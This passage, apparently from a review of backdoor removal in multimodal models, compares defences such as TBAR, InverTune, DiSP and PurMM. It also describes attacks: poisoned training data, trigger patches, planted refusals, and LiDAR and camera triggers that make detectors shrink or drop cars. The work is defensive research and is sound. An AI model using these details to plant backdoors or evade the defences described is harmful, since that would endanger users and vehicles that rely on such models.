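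The clean examples must therefore stay out of the forget set. When Abdelraheem and colleagues mixed some in, the trade-off between ASR and accuracy got worse. With clean examples included, the extra training also strengthens ordinary recognition, so subtracting the result weakens that recognition. A larger forget set brought no clear improvement.

In another test, the researchers computed the trigger vector from an ImageNet model and subtracted it from a SUN397 scene model backdoored with the same noise patch but a different target label. The attack success rate fell from 91.2% to 1.0%, and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.3%. The vector seems to represent the response to the patch more than the choice of label. For the blended trigger, the same transfer reduced accuracy by 12 points.

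#### When the trigger is unknown

All these results depend on having real triggered examples. For defenders who have none, the team combined TBAR with DECREE, an earlier search method for image encoders. DECREE looks for the smallest patch that gives all pictures similar vectors, so it doesn't need a list of possible labels. The defender stamps the recovered patch on clean pictures, checks which ImageNet class the model assigns them to, and uses that class as the target output in the forget set.

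Choosing α is harder in this case, because the defender can only measure the ASR of the reconstructed patch. The researchers noticed that the real attack continued to weaken after the reconstructed one had stopped working. They therefore raised α for about ten more steps, unless clean accuracy fell below a set limit. These are the results for models that had learned from captioned pictures, with both encoders trained on the poisoned data:

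| Model and trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, noise patch | 84.5% | 0.3% | 61.7% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B/32, blended noise | 99.7% | 0.9% | 61.4% | 55.6% |
| ViT-B/32, warp | 93.1% | 0.6% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| ViT-L/14, noise patch | 99.9% | 15.3% | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| ViT-L/14, blended noise | 99.9% | 1.2% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| ViT-L/14, warp | 99.8% | 0.0% | 74.8% | 74.4% |

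On the smaller model, the reconstructed noise patch worked as well for removing the backdoor as the real one, which had left an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.4%. Gradient ascent with the same reconstructions left the blended backdoor with an ASR of 76% on the smaller model and fully intact on the larger one.

The table has no rows for BadCLIP because DECREE's search doesn't detect it. TBAR's subtraction does work on this attack when given real triggered examples, cutting ASR on ViT-L/14 from nearly 100% to 0.1%.

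With the faint wave pattern, the model classified pictures with the recovered patch as televisions, although the attacker's target was "banana". The clean CLIP did the same, so the patch was a natural trigger of the kind that also causes problems for TIJO. The researchers found the true target by checking which class's score had risen most compared with the clean CLIP, which a defender who has only the suspect model couldn't do. TBAR then reduced the ASR from 99.0% to 5.4%, but also lowered accuracy by six points.

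### Identifying the target first

InverTune is also for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target. It avoids DECREE's difficulty with BadCLIP by looking for the target output first and then reconstructing the trigger.

To find the target, the defender searches for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern r that causes misclassification when added to any picture:

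maximise over r with ‖r‖ ≤ δ: average of (highest similarity with a wrong label − similarity with the right label)

The search treats all wrong labels equally, but in a backdoored model the attacker has made one label unusually easy to reach, so the perturbation tends to push pictures towards that label. The defender counts how many pictures the model assigns to each label with and without the perturbation, and takes the label with the largest increase as the attacker's target.

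In the model with the BadCLIP backdoor, the number of pictures labeled "mushroom" rose from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. Other attacks gave weaker signals. With the warped trigger, "mushroom" gained 26.4 percentage points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, gained 26.0. With BadEncoder, which attacks only the image encoder, "mushroom" gained only 4.2 points, though the label with the next-largest gain rose by just 0.6.

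The defender then reconstructs a trigger for that label. As in Neural Cleanse, it consists of a mask m and a pattern p. The loss in *InverTune* has four parts:

λ₁ × alignment + λ₂ × movement + λ₃ × visible change + λ₄ × ‖m‖₁

The alignment loss is −log of the probability that the model gives the target label to the triggered picture. The movement loss is the distance between the picture's vectors with and without the trigger, which keeps the search from settling on extreme vectors. The other two losses keep the picture looking much the same and the mask small. The reconstructed triggers activated the backdoors on 76% to 91% of pictures, compared with 80% to 98% for the original triggers. Some reconstructed triggers looked nothing like the attacker's.

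The last step adjusts the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger. For each layer, the defender computes the average activation μ over clean and over triggered pictures, and then:

difference = ‖μ_clean − μ_triggered‖ / ‖μ_clean‖

The method keeps the layers whose difference is more than one standard deviation above the mean, then uses a clustering algorithm to find the neurons in them that react most. In a ResNet-50, a convolutional image encoder, the last of four stages had a difference of 1.38, and none of the others exceeded 0.18. In ViT-B/32, the fourth and fifth of twelve blocks stood out. These differences show where the trigger has its largest effect, which may not be where the backdoor begins.

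Only the selected neurons change during training, which lowers:

sum over selected neurons of (activation on clean picture − activation on triggered picture)² + β × (new similarity − old similarity)²

The first term, a targeted forgetting loss, trains the model to produce the same activations for the triggered picture as for the clean one. The second, the preservation loss, compares each clean picture's similarity to its text with the value in the backdoored model, which is a usable reference because it works normally on clean pictures. This step needs only 64 clean pictures and 200 training steps, although the earlier ones use 50,000.

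The results depend heavily on β, the weight of the preservation term. With β at zero, the ASR was 0.004%, but clean accuracy was 0.12%, so the model was useless. At 0.5, the value the researchers chose, the ASR was 0.5% and accuracy was 55.3%. Raising β to 1.75 increased accuracy to 57.0% but also raised the ASR to 10.7%. As with ULRL, a defender without the real trigger would have to trust the published setting.

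#### How well it works

The researchers tested InverTune against six attacks on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.0% for BadEncoder and to about 0.5% or less for the others. BadCLIP's ASR fell from 98.4% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. The paper's abstract reports an average ASR reduction of 97.87%, but this is the figure for BadCLIP alone. The average reduction across all six attacks on ImageNet was 89.88 percentage points, mainly because some of the attacks had lower success rates before the defense was applied.

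Both early steps were necessary. When the researchers made the method assume "agaric" as the target, BadCLIP's ASR still fell to 1.0%, but it remained at 49% with "maillot", a swimsuit, and at 79% with "bee". When they skipped the reconstruction and trained the model to ignore the universal perturbation instead, the ASR was 54%. The trigger used in training has to have an effect reasonably close to that of the attacker's trigger, even if it looks different.

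The team also planted backdoors designed to resist trigger reconstruction. In one of these models, the recovered trigger worked on only 64% of pictures, but the final step still reduced the real trigger's attack success rate (ASR) to 0.01%. In a model with four backdoors, one round left three of them with an ASR above 20%, and a second round brought all four below 2.5%.

The search for a target uses the 1,000 ImageNet class labels, but CLIP accepts any text, so an attacker could choose a target outside that list. The team argues that the list would usually contain something close enough, as "agaric" was to "mushroom". But every target they tested was an object from the list. A person's name or a political slogan might have no close match on it, and the result for "bee" shows what can happen without one.

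### Comparing the four methods

The table uses the noise patch for comparison because all the groups tested it. The last column gives BadCLIP's ASR after each defence. The CleanCLIP figures come from Abdelraheem and colleagues.

| Method | Data needed | Knowledge assumed | ASR, noise patch | Clean accuracy | ASR left with BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | 100,000 clean pairs | None about the attack | 84.5% → 4.1% | 61.7% → 51.4% | 73.6% |
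| UBT | Whole poisoned training set | A clean earlier model | 80.9% → 0.0% | 62.6% → 61.5% | Not reported |
| TBAR, known trigger | 1,500 triggered pairs, 5,000 clean pictures to choose α | Trigger and target | 84.5% → 0.4% | 61.7% → 59.3% | 0.1% |
| TBAR with DECREE | Clean pictures | A trigger that DECREE can find | 84.5% → 0.3% | 61.7% → 60.3% | Not possible |
| InverTune | 50,000 clean pictures | A list with the target or something like it | 87.7% → 0.02% | 58.2% → 56.1% | 0.5% |

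The rows aren't directly comparable. InverTune's results are for a ResNet-50. The other methods' noise-patch results are for ViT-B/32, and the BadCLIP results for CleanCLIP and TBAR are for the larger ViT-L/14. The InverTune tests put the patch in a fixed corner, while Abdelraheem and colleagues put it in a random position.

All three groups ran CleanCLIP, and their results give some idea of how much such details matter. Against blended noise, it left an ASR of 0.05% in the tests by Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2.2% in those by Liu and colleagues and 52.4% in *InverTune*. *InverTune* used five times as much clean data as Abdelraheem and colleagues, but less than half the learning rate and a different encoder. Each group also ran CleanCLIP as a competitor to its own method. Differences of a percentage point or two between the other methods therefore mean very little.

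The choice of method depends largely on what data the defender has. TBAR suits defenders who have real triggered examples, because it is simple and removed every attack in the table. For defenders without such examples, there is better evidence for InverTune, because it also worked against BadCLIP. UBT makes sense mainly for defenders who trained the model themselves and still have the training data.

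### Whether any of these triggers involved text

CLIP is a multimodal model, but the backdoors in these experiments were almost entirely image backdoors. Text was used for the target outputs, which were captions about bananas or mushrooms.

Abdelraheem and colleagues tested TBAR only on triggers in images. In the ImageNet experiment above, the text encoder was frozen, so it could not have contained any of the backdoor. *InverTune* also tested only attacks with triggers in images, and its method searches for a pattern of pixels and adjusts neurons in the image encoder. The CleanCLIP results above all involved image triggers too. CleanCLIP's loss includes a term for captions, which might weaken a text trigger, but these tests provide no evidence that it does.

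UBT is the least clear case. Its "tokens" belong to the captions in the forget set and aren't part of the trigger. Liu and colleagues report that UBT cut the ASR of an attack they call TrojVQA, after the collection by Walmer and colleagues, from 96.2% to zero. This result probably concerns only a patch in the image, although they describe the attack as putting triggers in both image and text. Their general set-up adds triggers to pictures and replaces the captions with descriptions of the target, and they group TrojVQA with the noise patch as a patch attack. They also measured the ASR by having CLIP classify pictures, a task with no question in which to put a trigger word. If the trigger did have two parts, this would be the only removal of such a trigger among the four methods.

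TBAR would be the easiest of the four to extend to other triggers. It needs only triggered examples and a loss, so a defender who knew both parts of a dual-key trigger could put them in the forget set together. It is unclear whether the resulting vector would separate as cleanly from the rest of the model, since all the evidence for weight disentanglement here comes from image triggers.

InverTune searches only pictures, so it would probably miss a dual-key backdoor, as other such searches do. If the defender did find one in CLIP, removing it might be fairly easy, because each encoder would have to hold half of the rule and repairing either one should disable the backdoor. Both points are inferences from how CLIP works.

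## Removing backdoors from models that generate text or images

Unlike CLIP, a chatbot or an image generator has no list of possible outputs for a defender to search one by one. The forget set is also harder to build. For a chatbot, somebody has to write the correct output for each picture, which is a sensible sentence rather than a label.

The attacker's output may also be a small part of an otherwise fine answer. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one backdoor that puts a fixed tag at the start of the answer. Such an answer could still score quite high on overall similarity to a reference description, so researchers need a separate rule for deciding whether the attack worked.

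Every such rule misclassifies some outputs. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, count an attack as successful if the caption contains the word "banana". They acknowledge that this misses harmful answers with different wording, and it would also count a correct caption for a picture of a banana. Refusals are harder to judge, because a model may have a good reason to refuse. When Wan and colleagues hid 75% of a picture from a model with a refusal backdoor, the attack success rate rose slightly. They think the model refused because too little of the picture was visible for it to answer.

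Some defences for generative models change the weights of a trained model, some change the fine-tuning process, and others change only the input at run time. Strictly speaking, only the first kind is unlearning.

### Rewriting the answers in the poisoned data

Wan and colleagues work with multimodal diffusion language models. These models start with an answer made entirely of masks, which stand for missing words, and fill them in over several steps, whereas most chatbots write from left to right. They also work well when masks replace some of the vectors that represent the picture. If the replaced vectors carry the trigger, the backdoor doesn't activate and the model answers normally.

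DiSP (diffusion self-purification) uses those normal answers to repair the training data. It is for a defender who has trained a model on an outside dataset and still has that dataset, but doesn't know which examples are poisoned and has no clean data for comparison. For each training example, the defender scores every picture token, masks the highest-scoring 30% or 50% (depending on the model), and has the backdoored model answer again. The defender replaces the answer in the dataset with the new one but leaves any trigger in the picture. The defender then fine-tunes the backdoored model on the rewritten dataset, with a tenth as many passes as the attack took. The poisoned examples serve as a forget set with correct answers and the others as a preservation set, although the defender never learns which are which.

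The score for picture token i is:

sᵢ = ½ (JᵢΔeᵢ)ᵀ F (JᵢΔeᵢ), where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here Δeᵢ is the change in the token's vector when a mask replaces it, Jᵢ converts that change into changes in the model's score for each possible word, and p is the list of word probabilities. sᵢ approximates the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the token. Suppose the model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and masking the token would lower only the first word's score, by 1. Then sᵢ is ½ × (0.9 × 0.1) × 1² = 0.045. DiSP computes sᵢ at the first step, when the whole answer is still masked, because Wan and colleagues expect a triggered model to be confident of the attacker's answer from the start.

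They tested DiSP on two models, LLaDA-V and LaViDa. The trigger was a small black square, and the target output was a refusal, the inserted tag, or a description of a dog as a boat. The table gives the ASR on 200 triggered test pictures for each setting:

| Model and target output | Backdoored model | After more training on the clean examples only | After DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V, refusal | 98.5% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
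| LLaDA-V, inserted tag | 92.5% | 74.5% | 0.5% |
| LLaDA-V, dog as boat | 94.5% | 78.5% | 0.5% |
| LaViDa, refusal | 93.5% | 59.5% | 1.5% |
| LaViDa, inserted tag | 93.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LaViDa, dog as boat | 90.0% | 26.0% | 1.0% |

In these six settings, DiSP never lowered the score on MMMU, a broad test of questions about pictures, by more than 0.4 points.

The middle column is a stand-in for data filtering, and Wan and colleagues assumed a filter that removes exactly the right examples. Models that they trained only on clean data had an ASR of zero, so the column's poor results must come from further training of a model that already had the backdoor. These results are weaker evidence against filtering than they seem, because a defender who still had the original model could train it on the filtered data, with no backdoor to unlearn.

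A defender who has only the backdoored model can't do this. For them, the column is a warning that clean training may not be enough, since it wasn't enough to remove the text backdoors in Bouger and colleagues' control model.

DiSP has to mask the right tokens to work. When Wan and colleagues masked random tokens, or none, the repaired LLaDA-V still had an ASR of at least 88%. With the right tokens masked, DiSP also removed backdoors triggered by a patch of noise, by patches in all four corners and by a second picture blended over the first, leaving an ASR of 0.5% or less. Raising the share of poisoned data from 10% to 50% made little difference, probably because every extra poisoned example also becomes an extra corrected one.

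All of these triggers were in the picture. The way DiSP works suggests that masking picture tokens would leave a trigger word in the question untouched, so the model would write the attacker's answer into the supposedly purified dataset. It also suggests that a true dual-key trigger might be easier to handle. Masking the patch should be enough to get a normal answer, and the rewritten example would still contain both the patch and the word, as examples in a forget set must.

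### Training an image generator to ignore a phrase

In image generators, the trigger is in the text and the target output is in the picture, the reverse of the usual arrangement. *Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) removed such backdoors from Stable Diffusion v1.4. This model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Guided by the prompt, a network called the U-Net predicts which noise to remove. In one backdoored version, a trigger phrase made the model add a patch to the top left corner of the picture. In another, it made the whole picture black and white.

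The defender knows the phrase and has the backdoored model, but not the original one. The method compares the U-Net's behaviour on two prompts, such as "a majestic castle on a hill" with and without the trigger phrase. The backdoored model handles the clean prompt correctly, so its output there becomes the training target for the triggered prompt:

loss = (1 − α) × squared difference in predicted noise + α × squared difference in attention maps

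An attention map records how strongly one word of the prompt influences each part of the picture. The trigger phrase has no map in the clean prompt, so the researchers had to choose a target for it. They tried random noise, which scatters the phrase's influence over the picture; a blank map, which removes that influence; and the map of an unrelated word.

Random noise worked best against the patch, leaving all 100 test pictures clean. The blank map worked best against the black-and-white style, with 93 clean pictures. The unrelated word did much worse, with 45 clean pictures for the patch and 76 for the style. People judged whether each picture still showed the patch or the style, which is sensible because anyone can see these effects. Even with 100 clean pictures out of 100, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

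Most of the removal seems to come from matching the predicted noise. Without the attention maps, the method still cleaned 97 pictures in the patch test and 90 in the style test, and three pictures are too few to establish a difference. With the attention maps alone, it removed nothing. The researchers argue that the maps help keep the repaired model's pictures closer to those of the original, but they support this only with sample pictures.

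The trigger phrase had two words, and training on either word alone still removed the patch from at least 95% of the pictures. The earlier argument that half of a trigger gives a defender almost no signal may not apply here. It assumes that the attacker also trained the model on examples containing only one part of the trigger, and there is no sign of that in this attack.

One of the two words was "new", so a model that has learned to ignore it might draw an old car when someone asks for a new one. The researchers measured image quality with CLIP-IQA, which scores how good a picture looks and wouldn't reveal such a mistake.

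### Weakening the backdoor during fine-tuning

Fang and colleagues change the training process so that a model learns less of the backdoor in the first place. They fine-tune three image-reading models on data with 5% poisoned examples, without knowing which ones those are. For each picture, they make a second version with a random patch, covering 1% to 5% of the area, that they mask, shuffle or replace with noise. The loss is:

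task loss + λ₁ × feature difference + λ₂ × output similarity + λ₃ × overconfidence penalty

The λ₁ term makes the internal features similar for the two versions, so that the model relies less on any small region. The λ₂ term makes the output probabilities different. Penalising similar outputs should mainly affect the backdoor, on the reasoning that a backdoored model gives the same fixed answer to both versions, whereas ordinary descriptions vary a little. The last term prevents the probabilities from concentrating too much on a single word.

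The λ₂ term is questionable because it penalises a model for giving nearly the same output when a tiny part of the picture changes, which a good model should usually do. This penalty probably harms ordinary captions too. OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score, which measures how closely captions match those written by people, fell from 98.9 to 89.4 on clean pictures from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Fang and colleagues describe this loss as limited.

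The backdoors became weaker but survived. These are the ASRs for OpenFlamingo on COCO:

| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Local patch | 98.9% | 48.7% |
| Blended picture | 98.5% | 58.6% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 98.9% | 38.7% |
| Warp | 96.7% | 45.8% |
| Trigger that changes with each picture | 98.1% | 27.1% |
| Dual-key | 98.9% | 30.7% |

The dual-key result is the most relevant to multimodal models, and it was similar in the other two models, at 35.3% for Otter and 34.0% for BLIP-2. However, Fang and colleagues report the ASR only for the full trigger, so some of these dual-key backdoors may be text backdoors of the kind Walmer and colleagues found. The missing tests on partial triggers matter more because the defence alters only the picture.

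The caption scores under attack are also hard to interpret because the paper is unclear about whether they come from clean or triggered pictures. The CIDEr score was 1.5 after ordinary fine-tuning with the local patch and 45.5 with the defence. The paper's description of the tests suggests that the pictures were clean, in which case the attack had ruined the model and any owner would have noticed. The discussion of the results implies that they were triggered, in which case the higher score shows recovery from the attack but is little evidence of how the model performs in ordinary use.

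The method roughly doubles the computation for training but adds none at run time. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it has limited use for models already in service. Someone who downloads a backdoored chatbot could add the same terms to further fine-tuning, but the experiments don't cover that case.

### Checking or cleaning the input at run time

Two papers at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence present methods that don't change the model's weights. The papers share some authors and use similar tests on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5. In both, the main attacks put a trigger in 10% of the training pictures and aim to make the model refuse to answer.

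In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues first observe that LLaVA's answer depends more on the picture and less on the question when the picture contains the trigger. For example, given a picture of three cats, the model should answer "How many cats are there?" and "What colour is the sofa?" differently, but it refuses to answer either question if the trigger is present.

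Their detector, Trap on Text, replaces every token of the question with a random one and runs the model again. If the two answers share a phrase above a minimum length, the input is suspicious. The detector then compares the average entropy of the two answers. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible words at each position, measures how uncertain the model is. Nonsense questions normally make a model less certain, so if the entropy hardly changes, the detector classifies the input as triggered.

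Across two models, two question-answering datasets and two kinds of trigger, the detector lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 91–100% to at most 0.3%, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by no more than 0.01 points. When the attacker trained the model to refuse in varied wording, which makes shared phrases less likely, the ASR after detection was still under 5%. The method works without access to the weights, but it needs the probabilities of the output words, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

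Rong and colleagues also tried a trigger that combines a patch in the picture with the word "banana" at the end of the question. They report that the detector reduced its ASR from 32.0% to 4.5%, and from 21.8% to 0.7% when a blended picture replaced the patch. Both backdoors were weak even without the detector. A more basic problem is that the detector replaces the whole question, which also removes "banana". If the backdoor needed the word, the model would stop refusing, the two answers would differ, and the detector would classify the input as clean. The detector's success therefore suggests that most of these refusals depended on the picture alone. For the same reason, it would probably miss a trigger that is entirely in the text.

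Using a refusal as the target output also makes the backdoor easier to detect, because a refusal fits any question. A model with a backdoor that makes it mistake dogs for boats would answer "one boat" to one question and "a brown boat" to another. Its answers would change with the question, so the insensitivity that the method relies on might not appear. Rong and colleagues didn't test this kind of backdoor.

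Blocking a triggered input leaves the user without an answer. In *PurMM*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues try to recover the correct answer by removing the trigger from the picture's vectors. In the backdoored models, attention to the picture looks normal in the early layers and concentrates on the trigger in the later ones. PurMM groups the picture tokens in each layer by how much attention they receive and marks the group with the highest average. To avoid deleting too much, it then unmarks every token except those marked in the second half of the layers and their marked neighbors. It sets the vectors of the tokens that are still marked to zero and runs the model again.

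PurMM reduced the ASR for LLaVA on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 99.6% to 0.8%. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 0.4% to 83.9%, close to the 84.6% on clean pictures with PurMM. PurMM slightly lowered accuracy on clean pictures, which was 87.3% without it. Accuracy on triggered pictures is more informative than ASR alone, because a defence could bring ASR to zero by returning an empty answer.

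PurMM did less well on InternVL, where the ASR was still 8.5% on ScienceQA, 27.3% for captions and 31.5% on IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams. Using two or three patches to spread out the model's attention didn't help the attacker much, and the ASR on LLaVA was at most 3.6%. But all the triggers were local, and a pattern blended over the whole picture might leave no small group of tokens to remove.

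DiSP and PurMM both rely on the idea that hiding a few picture tokens gets a normal answer out of a backdoored model. A defender could therefore run PurMM on triggered pictures, save the recovered answers, and fine-tune an ordinary chatbot on the original pictures with those answers. This would turn PurMM from a run-time defence into an unlearning method. Neither paper tests this combination, and answers generated with part of the picture hidden could teach the model to overlook details.

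### Which component to edit

An edit can disable a backdoor only if the trigger's effect passes through the part that changes. The following table is an inference from the structure of LLaVA and similar chatbots, where only the picture passes through the vision encoder and projector:

| Location of the trigger | Edit the vision encoder or projector | Edit the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | Can block the trigger | Can remove the response |
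| Text only | No effect on the trigger | Can remove the response |
| Both parts required | Can block the picture part | Can remove the response to either part or to the combination |

Blocking a trigger in the encoder or projector can leave the backdoor's rule in the language model, as with the backdoors that were planted using only poisoned text but activated by pictures. Editing the language model's weights can remove the rule, but the model also uses those weights for all its ordinary writing and reasoning.

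The removal experiments give little help in choosing which component to edit, because the researchers edited the one that their attack had modified. Wan and colleagues trained only the projector, both to plant their backdoors and to remove them. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues edited only the U-Net because their attack had poisoned it, although other attacks on image generators put the backdoor in the text encoder. These results show that removal can work when the defender knows which component the attack modified. *BackdoorVLM* found that the encoder and the language model can each carry a backdoor on their own, so a defender who downloads a model does not know which one to edit.

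A company that sells fine-tuning is in a better position to remove a backdoor. The backdoors in the two AAAI papers came from LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. If the company trusts the original model and has kept the extra matrices separate, any backdoor from the customer's data must depend on those matrices. The company could discard them, but the model would also lose whatever the customer wanted it to learn. Alternatively, it could limit unlearning to the extra matrices. This too is an inference, since neither paper reports an attempt to repair the weights.

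The defender must also decide whether to compute the unlearning loss on the language model alone or through the whole model. Liu, Duan and colleagues (July 2026) compared these options in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, though for removing knowledge rather than backdoors. They trained Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 on two sets of memes, then tried to make the models forget a group of similar memes. Every method changed only the language model's weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether editing the encoder or projector would work better.

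Unlearning on the language model alone takes less compute because it uses only text. It often made the language model fail on text questions about the target memes. But when the researchers put the language model back into the full system and supplied the pictures, the system could often answer correctly again.

Computing the loss through the whole model avoids that blind spot but has caused other problems. On Hateful Memes with InternVL3, two standard methods left accuracy on the target memes at 73% and 77% when the pictures were present. On Covid Memes with Qwen2.5-VL, a third method reduced accuracy to zero on both the target memes and all the others.

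The method that Liu, Duan and colleagues propose uses both kinds of loss. It looks for starting weights θ from which a few steps of text unlearning will also work in the full model:

inner steps: θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − a × gradient of text loss(θₖ), starting from θ₀ = θ

outer step: θ ← θ − b × gradient with respect to θ of whole-model loss(θ_K)

Here a and b are step sizes and K is the number of inner steps. The outer loss measures both forgetting and preservation with pictures present, and its gradient passes back through all the inner steps. After this preparation, the defender needs only text to carry out an unlearning request. In the case where the two standard methods left accuracy on the target memes at 73% and 77%, this method reduced it to 18.2%, while accuracy on the memes to be kept was 83.4%.

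That 18.2% accuracy may be too low to count as forgetting, because guessing whether a meme is hateful would usually give a higher accuracy. The model may instead have learned to give the wrong answer for this group, much as gradient ascent can teach a classifier a new wrong label for triggered inputs.

The comparison strengthens the earlier concern that picture triggers may survive unlearning through text. Computing at least part of the loss through the whole model, on examples that mix text and pictures, might prevent this, but none of these studies tested that on a backdoor.

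## Camera, LiDAR, audio and motion sensor inputs

The sensors on a car or a robot all measure the same scene at about the same moment, whereas a chatbot can receive any question with any picture. If the camera shows a van 20 metres ahead, the LiDAR should return points from a van-sized surface at the same distance. A physical trigger that one sensor picks up will often leave traces in the other sensors' data, which makes a forget set harder to build.

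The system uses a calibration matrix, which records the camera's and LiDAR's relative position and orientation, to work out where each laser point would appear in the image. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describe how both early and late fusion depend on this projection. Early fusion uses it to join image features to the matching laser points, and late fusion uses it to pair LiDAR and camera boxes that overlap enough in the image. The sensors also have to be synchronised. If a car is moving at 20 metres per second and the camera fires 50 milliseconds after the laser, the image shows the car a metre away from its position in the scan.

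### Pasting a trigger into one stream

*LoRA as Oracle* builds a forget set by stamping the trigger onto clean inputs. When a model fuses data from several sensors, a forget set built this way can teach it the wrong thing.

Suppose a backdoor makes a camera-LiDAR detector miss any car with a certain cargo bag on its roof. The defender pastes the bag into 1,000 pictures, leaves the laser scans unchanged, and trains the detector to find the cars. In every example, the camera shows a bag but the laser beams return from whatever is behind it. The detector could learn to ignore the bag, as the defender intends, or it could learn to rely on the LiDAR whenever the camera shows an object that the LiDAR doesn't detect. In the second case, a real bag, which does return laser points, may still activate the backdoor, and the detector may get worse at noticing real objects that return few points. A test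 on more pasted pictures would show an attack success rate (ASR) of zero in both cases.

This is an inference from how fusion works, and nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is. To avoid the effect, the defender would also have to add the bag to the scan, with points at the right distance and spacing, and delete the points that the bag would have blocked. For a model that uses several frames, the defender would have to do this in every frame. The defender could use a simulator or record a real bag with the car's own sensors, but both take far more work than editing pictures. A flat sticker is easier because it hardly changes the shape of the car, so a picture with a pasted sticker and the original scan roughly match what the sensors would have recorded.

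The attacker, too, may have pasted the trigger into only one sensor stream. The model could then have learned the resulting disagreement between sensors as part of the trigger, and the forget set would need both examples with that disagreement and physically consistent ones. Khan and colleagues list the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as one of the main gaps in vehicle perception research.

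### Measuring success on boxes

A detector produces a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class and a confidence score. Researchers therefore replace clean accuracy with mean average precision (mAP) on scenes without a trigger. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a real object's box is high enough:

IoU = volume that both boxes share / volume that the two boxes cover together

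Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision (AP) averages precision over different levels of recall, and mAP is the mean AP over the classes.

The definition of attack success rate (ASR) depends on what the attacker wants to happen to the bounding box. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the share of attacked boxes that shrink when the trigger is present, or the share that disappear. It sets no minimum amount of shrinkage. It also reports mean average precision (mAP) on triggered scenes, which falls when the attack works.

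Attack success rate (ASR) and mean average precision (mAP) on clean scenes can be misleading when read separately. One older attack the researchers tested had an ASR of 49% on the MVX-Net detector, but the detector's mAP on clean scenes was only 18.9%, compared with 93.8% without poisoning. They explain that the detector had learned to predict small boxes whether or not the trigger was present, so it had no real backdoor.

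The same caution applies after unlearning. A detector that puts the missing car's box back in the wrong place would have an ASR of zero for disappearance but still be dangerous. Comparing its boxes on triggered scenes with the true ones would reveal this, much as accuracy on triggered inputs reveals trigger shifting in a classifier. Even a good per-frame measure may not be enough for vehicles that track objects over time, because a tracker links boxes across frames and can keep tracking a car through a frame in which the detector missed it. For these vehicles, the important measure is how long the car stays missing.

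### A camera trigger that changes 3D boxes

The main attack by Chaturvedi and colleagues makes cars look smaller to a camera-LiDAR detector. They poisoned 15% of the training data from KITTI, a collection of street recordings, by adding a small square to the cars in the pictures and shrinking the cars' labelled boxes by 75%. They didn't change the LiDAR scans. The table gives results for three detectors, and its last column shows the range for three older camera attacks.

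| Detector | Clean mAP without backdoor | Clean mAP with backdoor | mAP on triggered scenes | ASR | ASR of older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 93.8% | 88.7% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 39–49% |
| Focals Conv-F | 94.8% | 95.1% | 28.0% | 90.5% | 5–8% |
| EPNet | 94.4% | 95.7% | 8.3% | 92.4% | 6–95% |

A trigger in the camera image alone can control the 3D output, even though the LiDAR measures the car's size correctly. The experiments used recorded scenes with the square trigger added digitally, so they don't show how well a real sticker would work on the road.

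The older attacks mostly failed because of how these detectors combine the sensors. MVX-Net and Focals Conv-F use image features only where a laser point lands. Usually only 25 to 35 of the trigger's 225 pixels were used, and these changed from scan to scan. The *BadFusion* trigger is designed to survive this sampling. EPNet interpolates between neighbouring image features, and two of the three older attacks worked on it more than 90% of the time. Fusion can therefore weaken a camera trigger by accident, but the effect depends on how the detector samples image features.

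The sampling also matters for trigger inversion, in which a defender tries to reconstruct the trigger. A search over the picture would get its signal mainly through the places where laser points land, so each picture would need its matching scan, and a pattern recovered from a few scans might have gaps. This is also an inference, since Chaturvedi and colleagues didn't try trigger inversion.

Repairing the camera branch might not remove the backdoor either. In MVX-Net, the ResNet that extracts the image features stayed frozen during training, so the backdoor must be in the layers after it. Replacing the ResNet with a clean copy would leave the backdoor in place, even if the trigger appears in the camera image.

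*BadFusion* also contains what appears to be the only published attempt to remove a backdoor from a camera-LiDAR detector by changing its weights. The researchers first trained MVX-Net with a strong penalty on large weights, to push it away from its backdoored state, and then fine-tuned it normally. The ASR fell only from 95.3% to 93.1%, and clean mAP fell from 88.7% to 87.2%. The method has no forget set, so its failure doesn't show that targeted unlearning would fail. The paper doesn't specify whether the fine-tuning data were clean. If they still contained poisoned scenes, the training would have reinforced the backdoor.

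### A trigger made of laser points

Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, put the trigger in the LiDAR data alone. The trigger, a compact cluster of extra points, makes the PointPillars detector report a pedestrian or cyclist as a car. They poisoned 16 of 3,260 training scans, or 0.5%. An attack counted as successful if the person disappeared from the output and a car appeared within three metres of the cluster. The attack succeeded for 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists, an average of 73%.

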